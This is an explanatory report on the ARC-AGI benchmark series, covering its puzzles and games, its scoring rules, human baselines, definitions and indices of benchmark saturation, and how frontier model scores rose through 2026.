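# Will the next generation of multimodal models raise ARC-AGI scores, and how can benchmark saturation be forecast?

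## What ARC-AGI tests and why the next model became a question

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks for artificial intelligence. Its tasks are abstract puzzles and, in the newest version, small video games, all meant to be unfamiliar to the test-taker. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he wanted to measure that rather than how many skills it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series. It released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026.

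People can solve ARC-AGI tasks without preparation, but AI models mostly failed them when each version of the benchmark launched. Since 2024, followers of the benchmark have kept asking whether the next frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would do much better. Most frontier models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. By 2024, developers were also making them multimodal, able to take in images and sometimes sound or video as well as text. This seemed a good reason to expect much higher scores, because the test looks like a set of pictures.

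### Grid puzzles

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver has to infer a hidden rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes each grid as having at most 30 rows and 30 columns, with each cell holding one of ten values, which people see as colours. A typical task has three example pairs, each with an input grid and the output grid that the rule makes from it. The solver then gets a test input and has two attempts to build the missing output.

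In an invented task of this kind, the first input is a black grid with a straight blue bar three cells long and, below it, a straight red bar five cells long. In the output, the red bar has turned yellow and nothing else has changed. The rule could be "red turns yellow", "the lowest bar turns yellow" or "the longest bar turns yellow". The second pair has a red bar of four cells and, below it, a blue bar of six. Here the blue bar turns yellow, so the rule isn't about red. In the third pair, the longest bar is green and sits at the top, and it turns yellow too, so only the rule about length fits all three pairs. The test grid has four bars in colours that none of the examples used, and the longest is orange. The correct answer copies the grid and turns the orange bar yellow, and a single wrong cell makes the answer fail. The next task has a different rule.

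To solve this puzzle, a person uses the idea that a run of same-coloured cells is one object, and then counts and compares. Chollet calls such basic ideas core knowledge, a term from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on what young children understand. Core knowledge covers objects, simple geometry and topology (such as inside and outside) and elementary arithmetic, and children typically have it before the age of four. Because the tasks assume no other knowledge, a model gains little from training on much of the internet's text.

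ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules more complex. Its tasks require solvers to chain several steps, apply rules in a set order, or treat a shape as a symbol for something else. In an ARC-AGI-2 version of the bar puzzle, a small key in the corner might show which colour the longest bar should take, and the bar might then have to slide until it hits a wall. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

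The human baseline on these tests is usually given as "100%", which means that people can solve every task, not that a typical person would. For ARC-AGI-1, the figure comes from two people who took the private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved everything. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, out of the two to ten who tried each one. A typical person scores much lower. An independent study of 1,729 crowd-workers, cited in the LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, found averages of 76% on ARC-AGI-1's training tasks and 64% on its public evaluation tasks.

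### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 drops the examples and consists of 135 turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

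A language model can't press keys, so it needs a harness, software that shows it the task, stores its notes and passes on its moves. At launch the prompt told the model that it was playing a game and that its goal was to win, but the model had to find out what counted as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post by ARC Prize, describes one of the public games, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to discover all of that by trying moves and watching what happens.

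Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries. They again allowed only core knowledge, which here also includes intuitive physics (things fall and bounce) and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

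Human testing for ARC-AGI-3 followed the earlier pattern. Around ten members of the public tried each game once, in person, in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the counts for the 25 public games, which add up to 342 attempts and 145 completions (42%). All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest.

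### How the games are scored

The score on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 is the share of tasks solved. ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many moves the solver needed, because someone who understands a new situation quickly should waste few of them. ARC Prize calls this measure Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), referred to here as the "action efficiency score". Only moves sent to the game count, and a model can think for any length of time between them.

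Suppose a human baseline of h moves for a level, and an AI that finishes it in a moves. The level score is then

(h / a)²

up to a cap. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The square is there to punish blundering about. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves on a level. This costs the model little, since a win at that point would earn only 4%.

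The game score is a weighted average over levels. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and unfinished levels score zero. In a six-level game, for example, the weights add up to 21. If an AI matches the human baseline on levels 1 to 3, needs twice as many moves as the baseline on levels 4 and 5, and never finishes level 6, it earns 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 points for the first three levels and a quarter of 4 + 5, or 2.25 points, for the next two. Its game score is 8.25/21, or 39%, even though it completed five of the six levels. A further rule caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 15/21, or 71%. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

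Accounts of the human baseline h differ because ARC Prize changed its definition. According to The Decoder, h at the March 2026 launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players, with the best excluded as a possible outlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the change to 14 April 2026. Since then, h has been the median number of moves among players who completed the level, as the September post describes. When an even number of players finish, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the third lowest of four.

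ARC Prize gave luck as the reason. In at least one level an early choice, made before the player could know better, put the shortest route out of reach, and a baseline set by one very fast run turned that bad luck into a low score. On the same day the cap on a level rose from 100% to 115% of the baseline, so that a very good level can make up for a slightly poor one. (As printed in the revised paper, the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. The paper's own text and ARC Prize's scoring rules both put the maximum at 115%.)

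ARC Prize estimated that the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores at a time when frontier models scored below 1%, but the effect could be much larger for a model that finishes most levels. For example, if the second-best player needed 20 moves and the median player 30, an AI that takes 30 moves gets 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The high scores from later in 2026 all use the new rule, so they aren't directly comparable with scores under the March rule. The new standard is still stricter than the performance of the average person tested, because the median covers only people who completed the level.

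### Hidden tasks and two kinds of contest

A test can't measure how models handle novel problems once the answers are in their training data, so each version of ARC-AGI includes tasks that the public never sees. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private set by sending the tasks to the companies' servers. The companies agree not to keep the data, but some leakage is possible. The private set is used only in the competition. ARC-AGI-2 launched with 1,000 public training tasks and three other sets of 120 tasks each (one public, one semi-private and one private), according to eWeek. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private.

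The precaution matters because scores can differ between public and semi-private tasks. In June 2024, *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* listed icecuber, an entry from ARC Prize's 2020 contest, at 39% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on the semi-private ones. Part of such a gap can come from one set being harder than the other, and ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder for ARC-AGI-3. The launch paper describes the public games as the easier ones. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize calls them harder than the semi-private games and expects models to score lower on them. The policy is probably more reliable because it followed months of testing.

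These sets produce two kinds of ranking, which news reports often conflate. For the verified leaderboard, ARC Prize itself tests frontier models on the semi-private tasks, once each, by default without web search or other tools. Models don't have to be multimodal. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but the ARC-AGI-3 runs it published in September 2026 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000.

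The prize competition runs on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, and uses the private tasks. Entries have no internet access, which excludes models available only through a company's servers, and winners must publish their code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the computing budget for Kaggle systems as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task. The grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 required a score of 85% within those limits. Kaggle scores therefore measure what small, specialised, open systems can do on a tight budget, while the verified leaderboard is the relevant one for forecasting whether the next frontier model will do better.

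### The exchange of June 2024

The best-known version of the question dates from the day the million-dollar ARC Prize launched. In *Francois Chollet*, an interview with Chollet and Knoop, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel first asked why the biggest LLM a year later wouldn't simply saturate the benchmark, or score near its ceiling. The question was bold because GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, had just scored 5% on the semi-private tasks.

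Chollet answered that an LLM is an "interpolative memory". It stores a vast number of patterns and small solution programs from its training data and retrieves the one that fits a given problem. A bigger model stores more, so it scores higher on any test that can be solved with stored patterns. He thought most tests were like this, including the school mathematics problems on which models already scored 95%. ARC was different because no stored program fits a new task, so the solver has to assemble one on the spot from pieces it knows. Chollet thought that LLMs couldn't do this.

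Patel then offered another explanation for the low scores. Humans have evolved a sense of space over a very long time, and they see an ARC task as a picture. A language model gets the same task as a string of digits, which a person would struggle with too. Models with multimodal training from the start were just arriving, and Patel asked why they wouldn't immediately be much better at this kind of spatial reasoning.

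"That's an empirical question," Chollet said, and he expected an answer within months. He doubted that images would matter much. A photograph is very hard to read as a sequence of pixels, but an ARC grid is small and has only ten symbols, and language models are good with sequences. He also pointed out that an LLM trained on a set of ARC tasks does fine on small variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids and represent the rules, but it fails on unfamiliar tasks. This is decent evidence that models can parse the grids to some extent. It is weaker evidence that seeing the grid wouldn't help a model find an unfamiliar rule, because the variations in his test used familiar rules.

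Patel also challenged Chollet with a result from Jack Cole, an independent competitor who had reached 35% with a model of only 240 million parameters, very small for the time. Human scores on such puzzles also vary, Patel argued, so perhaps models were already within the human range and would soon move up it. Chollet replied that Cole's model had trained on millions of generated ARC-like tasks and kept training during the test, adjusting to the examples in each new puzzle. Without the training during the test, he said, the score fell to 1 or 2%.

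Patel and Chollet were closer on this point than they sounded. Patel reported that people who believed in scale also expected models to need some way to work through a problem while answering, but considered it a fairly simple addition to a bigger model. Chollet agreed that it was needed but denied that it was simple: "It is everything." The main disagreement was over how hard this ability would be to build and how soon it would appear in an ordinary new model from a large lab.

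Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year but would not rule it out, and he said that if one did, he would want to know how. He would still consider a high score memorisation if the model had trained on millions of similar puzzles. He would change his mind if there were a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new. A forecast can therefore be right about an ARC-AGI score without settling whether the model memorised or adapted.

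*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of 4 December 2026. The winning Kaggle entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, the best frontier models scored 81.2% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% with one that preserves a model's reasoning between moves. The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test whether AI can come up with genuinely new ideas.

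## What saturation means and how quickly benchmarks reach it

A bet made in March 2026 that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year would have been hard to settle. The best December scores were 81.2% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves reasoning. The lower score is short of the 85% needed for the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize. Researchers also use "saturated" in at least four ways, so a forecast has to specify the benchmark version, set of tasks, harness, score and date in advance.

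### Four definitions of saturation

The simplest definition of saturation is a fixed threshold, such as ARC Prize's 85%. Anyone can check whether a score has crossed it, which makes it the best choice for a bet. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses 80%, and by that rule models had saturated 27 of the 52 benchmarks it covers. But the number is arbitrary, and whether a model passes can depend on how its score is measured. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. On a stricter measure requiring consistent success over repeated tries and closely related prompts, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. All five pass an 85% threshold on single tries, but at least one fails it on the stricter measure.

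Another definition is human parity. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) gives the example of SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019 on which models passed the human level within eighteen months. It is hard to decide which humans to compare models with. On ARC-AGI-1, a model at 80% is above the average crowd-worker but well below the usual baseline of 100%.

Models can also outscore people long before a test stops being useful. Experts with PhDs correctly answer 65% of the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond, according to the *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five best models in its data scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, far above the experts but still several points apart. The paper leaves human baselines out of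 its definition of saturation for this reason, and because good baselines often don't exist.

A third definition could account for faulty questions. If 10% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect solver scores about 90%, so it would make sense to call the benchmark saturated at that score. A much higher score suggests that the model has learned the faulty answers. But estimates of a benchmark's ceiling can differ widely. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate that 5–10% of tasks have errors, and a later audit by OpenAI found many more. For the related SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which would put the ceiling near 70%. ARC-AGI-2 and 3 should have ceilings close to 100%, because people have solved all their tasks.

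Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as the loss of a benchmark's power to separate the best models. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. The distinction matters for forecasting because scores on a stagnated benchmark may still have plenty of room to rise.

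### What counts as a substantial advance

People who ask about the next model often don't mean saturation at all. They want to know whether it will do much better than the last one, and "much better" needs a definition too. One option is a gain of at least 10 percentage points. Another is a gain of at least one unit of log-odds. For a score s, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Scores below 50% have negative log-odds, so 27% has −1. A gain of one unit multiplies the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks by about 2.7.

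| Old score | New score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Substantial by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 | 1.1 | log-odds only |
| 30% | 55% | 25 | 1.0 | both |
| 45% | 57% | 12 | 0.5 | points only |
| 93% | 98% | 5 | 1.3 | log-odds only |

The two definitions are equally strict for a model that starts at about 7% or about 83%. Between those scores, the log-odds definition is stricter, and near the middle of the scale a gain of one unit requires almost 25 points. Outside that range, the 10-point definition is stricter, and a model that starts above 90% cannot meet it.

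Percentage points match what most people mean by a better score, but they understate progress at both ends of the scale. Going from 93% to 98% removes more than two-thirds of the remaining failures. Log-odds capture this, but they exaggerate noise near zero and are undefined at 0% and 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is a gain of more than one log-odds unit, but a model can achieve it by finishing the tutorial levels of two or three more games out of 55. For scores that low, it's safer to require both a one-unit gain and a minimum gain in percentage points.

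### Measuring saturation with an index

To measure how well a benchmark separates the best models, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores. They start from the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if the benchmark had used a different sample of similar questions. For a model with score s,

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^α

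n is the number of questions and n_eff is the "effective" number. Setting α = 1 gives the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which makes n_eff the square root of n, because some of their benchmarks have a few dozen questions and others have hundreds of thousands. With the textbook formula, the errors on the huge benchmarks would be so small that those benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated.

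The next step combines the errors of the first model (s₁) and the fifth (s₅):

SE_Δ = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap between the two scores by this error gives R, and the index follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

index = exp(−R²)

If the five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high.

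For example, the best model might score 93% and the fifth 90% on a test with 120 tasks, the size of each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. With α = 0.5, the effective number of tasks is √120, or about 11. The standard errors are 7.7 points for the first model and 9.1 for the fifth, which combine to 11.9. Dividing the 3-point gap by this combined error gives R = 0.25, so the index is exp(−0.25²), or about 0.94. With α = 1, all 120 tasks count, the combined error is 3.6 points, R is 0.83, and the index is about 0.50. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 therefore moves the same scores from "very high" to "moderate" saturation.

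When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks kept their label. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated. It also treats the models' scores as independent, although all the models answer the same questions. Comparing models question by question can often distinguish ones that the index does not.

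A more serious problem for forecasters is that the formula doesn't test whether scores are near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling, however low its score.

The index can be high even when every model scores near zero. In March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The widest gap this allows is between a best model at 1% and a fifth at 0%. With the 55 semi-private games and α = 0.5, that gap gives an R of 0.27 and an index of 0.93, and any other set of scores below 1% gives an index at least that high. Akhtar and colleagues report a slightly lower index, 0.92, for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

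MATH-500 was saturated, while ARC-AGI-3 had stagnated. The high index for ARC-AGI-3 meant that no model was much better than the others. It did not predict the rise to 81% that followed within about nine months. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a stagnated benchmark may separate models again after a change in how models work, such as the arrival of reasoning models. Forecasts that use the index should report the best score alongside it.

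### What 60 benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks. They began with 190 that large developers had used in 61 reports between January 2022 and November 2025, kept those in at least five reports, and added some from highly cited papers and others to fill gaps in areas such as multilingual testing. Of the 60, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Some of the 29 have stagnated rather than saturated. LiveBench, for example, whose questions are regularly replaced, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%.

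They also tested six expectations about which benchmarks saturate faster.

| Expected to saturate faster | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, compared with private ones | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 are private |
| English-only tests, compared with multilingual ones | More saturation in English-only tests | Multilingual tests are younger (33 months on average, against 49) |
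| Synthetic tests, compared with human-written ones | Not confirmed; expert-curated tests show less saturation than crowdsourced ones | Crowdsourced tests are older, and fully synthetic ones are very new |
| Multiple-choice and similar tests, compared with free-form ones | No clear difference | Few; the two groups have similar ages |
| Older and more popular tests | Somewhat more saturation with age; popularity adds little once age is included | The age trend alone isn't statistically significant |
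| Tests built from templates | No significant difference | Only 14 of the 60 use templates |

Age and size are the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that includes all the properties. In the raw figures, the difference by age is modest, with 43% of benchmarks released within the previous two years saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. The difference may be small partly because developers stop reporting benchmarks that no longer separate their models, so the old ones still in use are unusually durable.

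The effect of size is partly built into the index. A test with 10,000 questions has ten times the effective size of a test with 100, so the same gap between models gives an R about three times as large and a lower index. Larger tests do measure small differences better, but the finding doesn't show that models take longer to master larger tests.

Two of the results are directly relevant to ARC-AGI, which relies on hidden tasks and careful human design. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that private test sets don't prevent saturation, but their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a useful effect. A model that has really become better at the task will score higher even if the answers are hidden.

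The evidence for expert curation is somewhat better, since expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI as one example, describing it as unsaturated despite long exposure. But by December 2026, models had largely solved all three versions.

The study also covers only one point in time, so it shows how many benchmarks were saturated but not how long each took to saturate, which a forecast needs.

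### How long four well-known benchmarks took

The table below applies ARC Prize's 85% threshold to four widely used benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bugs and other issues from open-source software for models to fix. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions, mostly on academic subjects.

| Benchmark | Launch | First score | Time to 85% | Recent best score |
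|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | about 30 months | over 90% (January 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | at most 20 months | 94.5% (June 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 18 to 22 months | 93.9% (June 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | under 10% | not reached by mid-2026 | 55.5%, or 64.7% with tools (mid-2026) |

GPT-3 set the first MMLU score, and GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023. By January 2025 models had exceeded 90%, which *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gave as a reason for building a harder test.

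When GPQA Diamond was introduced, GPT-4 scored 38.8%. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 87.7%. The website CodingFleet lists Claude Fable 5 at 94.5% and GPT-5.5 at 93.0%, a difference of three questions out of 198. Artificial Analysis (2026) called the test saturated and removed it from its index of model ability on 4 September 2026.

Even a score this high depends on how refusals are counted. Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a safety measure, and when the company Vals AI tested it, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it refused. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18% with these substitute answers and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. A forecast about GPQA Diamond could therefore be right or wrong because of a refusal policy, even if the model's knowledge of science stayed the same.

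Humanity's Last Exam hasn't reached the threshold. Artificial Analysis tests models without tools on the exam's 2,158 text-only questions, and Claude Fable 5 had the best score on its leaderboard, at 55.5%. With tools such as web search, Claude Mythos Preview reached 64.7% in April 2026, according to the score tracker AI Stats. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says the organisers changed the test slightly before fixing the final set in April 2025, removing faulty questions and ones that a web search could easily answer. Model scores stayed about the same.

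Testers can also stop using a benchmark before models reach the threshold. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the full Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy test and uses a selection of 1,000 questions instead. A forecast should therefore distinguish between testers dropping a benchmark and models scoring 85% on it.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining tasks explained the slow progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for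 the decision.

One problem is that many tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details missing from the task description. For instance, one test imports a function by name, so a correct fix fails if the function has a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

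The other reason is that models had seen some of the answers. The tasks come from public code that many developers use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some of them. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only its ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone.

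The audit found problems in 59.4% of 138 tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. It covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score, 80.9%, was close to that ceiling, so it was reasonable to think that progress on the test was nearly over.

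But the best score then rose to 93.9% by June, a gain of 13 points and 1.3 units of log-odds. At 93.9% a model fails only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 faulty ones. Training exposure probably explains some of this. Models may also have become better at guessing what the original programmers would have done, which is enough to pass some badly written tests. The ceiling from the audit would have misled a forecaster because models can pass some faulty tasks.

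The harness also affects scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, upgraded its software for the benchmark in February 2026, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Passing the benchmark's tests also doesn't mean that a fix is good enough to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects to review fixes that had passed, and they judged many of the fixes not good enough to merge. SWE-bench Verified was therefore near saturation by 2026 even though models could still improve at the skill it was meant to measure.

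### Are the times getting shorter?

In the table, the time to 85% falls from 30 months for MMLU to about 20 for GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a cycle that once took years now takes months. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit this pattern, but it also started much lower. Designers now aim for low starting scores. The same paper recommends designing new benchmarks so that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10%. It also cites SWE-bench creator Ofir Press, who suggests questions so hard that models three times as good would still get zero.

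Measuring progress in log-odds roughly corrects for the benchmarks' different starting scores. MMLU scores rose about 0.8 log-odds units a year until they passed 85%, and GPQA Diamond scores rose at least 1.4. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Verified rose 1.8 to 1.9 units a year up to mid-2026. Guessing alone earns 25% on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and correcting for this raises their rates to about 1.0 and 1.9. With that correction, scores on the three newer benchmarks rose nearly twice as fast as on MMLU. However, this compares only four tests, and training exposure inflates scores on at least one of them.

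Averaging only the benchmarks that have already saturated could also create a false trend. Suppose that half of all benchmarks take one year to saturate and half take four, and that this never changes. By the end of 2026, both kinds launched in 2020 have saturated, and their average time is two and a half years. Of those launched in mid-2025, only the one-year kind has saturated, so the average of the known times is one year, and saturation wrongly appears to have sped up.

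This problem is likely to be large, because most unsolved benchmarks are new. Of the 25 benchmarks in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* that hadn't reached 80%, 15 came out in 2025 and 8 in 2024. A list of saturation times leaves out all 25. It would be better to take every benchmark launched in a given year, solved or not, and measure what share passed the threshold within a set period, such as 18 months.

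Using famous benchmarks also biases estimates of saturation time, in both directions. Developers work hardest on the benchmarks that everyone watches, which shortens the times, but a test that models solve within weeks of its launch rarely becomes famous, so the fastest cases are missing. The log-odds comparison avoids part of this problem because it includes Humanity's Last Exam, which is not yet saturated. The comparison is decent evidence that progress sped up after MMLU, but weak evidence about how much.

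It would also have predicted progress on ARC-AGI-3 poorly. At 1.9 units a year, models would need more than three years to go from 1% to 85%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they covered almost all of that distance in about nine months.

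## How ARC-AGI scores rose with each model generation

New flagship models have raised ARC-AGI scores greatly but unevenly since 2024. Roughly two-thirds of them left the record about the same, and a few raised it by 20 points or more. Unless marked otherwise, the scores below are for the semi-private tasks at each model's best setting. The setting can affect the score as much as the model does. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in ARC Prize's tests, depending on reasoning effort.

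### ARC-AGI-1: one jump, then a long wait

GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier.

OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored well above GPT-4o. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published two scores for a preview of o1's successor, o3. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per task, at about $26 a task. With 1,024 attempts per task it scored 87.5%, but that run cost about $456,000 for 100 tasks, far over the $10,000 limit, so only the lower score qualified for the leaderboard.

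OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks and never released that version. The o3 that customers got in April 2025 scored lower. In August 2025, the best new flagship models still scored below the preview. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* gives about 68% for xAI's Grok 4 and 65.7% for GPT-5. A forecaster who tracked only the highest score would have seen no progress for eight months. But GPT-5 cost 51 cents a task, about a fiftieth of what the preview cost at its cheaper setting, so models were improving quickly at any given price.

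By 1 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 92.5% at $2.33 a task, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* (2026), from the score tracker AnotherWrapper, listed GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% in October, which leaves each model one or two unsolved tasks out of 100.

The price per task fell even faster than scores rose. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that this Chinese model, whose weights anyone can download, scored 89.0% at two cents a task in July 2026. The o3 preview had scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a task, so the price of this level of performance fell by a factor of more than 200,000 in 19 months.

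### ARC-AGI-2: about a year from launch to 85%

When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, the best models scored in the low single digits. By August, Grok 4 had scored about 16% and GPT-5 had scored 9.9%.

ARC Prize (2025) reported in its December results post that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. A system from the company Poetiq that has a model repeatedly check and revise its own answers scored 54%. IntuitionLabs, a software consultancy, describes this as the first verified result above 50%. Poetiq's score belongs in a separate series from the scores of models alone, because the improvement came partly from the software around the model.

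Scores then rose quickly. IntuitionLabs puts Claude Opus 4.6 between 69% and 75%, and by March 2026 the best standard model was at about 77%. *ARC-AGI-2*, another score tracker, from There's AI For That, lists GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.4, at 83.3%, and has GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on 23 April 2026.

April counts as the month in which a model reached the threshold only if self-reported scores are accepted, because the tracker labels the GPT-5.5 score as self-reported. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a score of 90.4% on 24 July, so July is the latest defensible date for a verified pass. Sampling error makes the date less certain, because a score of 85% on a test of 120 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, and GPT-5.5 could easily have scored above or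 below the threshold.

Later models did not always score higher. Opus 4.8, tested five weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, scored only 72.1%. This may understate its ability, because server timeouts stopped ARC Prize from finishing the run at the model's highest setting.

### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to above 80%

The table lists the date each result was published, which can be weeks after the model's release. ARC Prize began using the name "Standard" in September 2026, and earlier scores in that column come from the only official harness it had at the time.

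| Result published | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | – |
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | – |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| 1 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
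| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 4 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 4 December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
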